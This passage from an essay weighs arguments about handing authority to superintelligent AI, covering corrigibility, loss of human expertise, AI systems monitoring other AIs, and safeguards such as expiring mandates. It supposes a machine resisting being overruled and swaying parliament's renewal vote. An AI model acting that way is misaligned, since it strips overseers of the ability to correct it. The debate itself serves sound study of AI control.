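Some people support a handover because they think the alternatives are worse. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a leading AI company who did not want machines to rule but feared extinction more, and believed that nobody could now stop superintelligence. On this view, people can still hope to choose the AI's values. Alexander is more positive about a handover. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo objects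 that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

A right to take decisions back would answer part of this objection, but only as long as people could use it, which would require them to notice that something was wrong. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If he is right, voters won't know what a policy is doing and so won't be able to correct it.

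They would also need people who could do the work. If a tenth of a ministry's experienced officials left each year and nobody replaced them, only about a third would remain after ten years. States can lose even vital skills this way. In the 2000s, American engineers renovating nuclear warheads found they no longer knew how to make a secret material called Fogbank. The factory had kept few records, and most of the people who had made Fogbank in the 1980s had retired or left. Relearning the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

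Finally, the machine would have to accept being overruled, a property AI researchers call corrigibility. Activists would say that developers have to build it in before the machine becomes powerful, since nobody could add it later if the machine resisted. Advocates of merging might reply that enhanced citizens would understand the machine better and notice problems sooner. That would help while the machine still obeyed, but a person who understood exactly what had gone wrong might still be unable to stop it. Land would expect humans to keep the formal right to overrule the machine long after they had lost the ability to do so.

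Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to keep control, hopes trustworthy AI systems could monitor the others and stay ahead of the dangerous ones. As Mowshowitz points out, this would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks every plan that involves building superintelligence leads either to a handover or to something worse, so the only better plan he knows is not to build it.

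A state that gave a machine authority anyway could make that authority expire every year unless parliament renewed it. If parliament did nothing, power would return to people. The machine might still influence the vote, especially if members of parliament relied on its advice. The state could also periodically take back control for a week. Some decisions would be worse during those weeks, but officials would stay in practice, and people would find out whether they could actually regain control.
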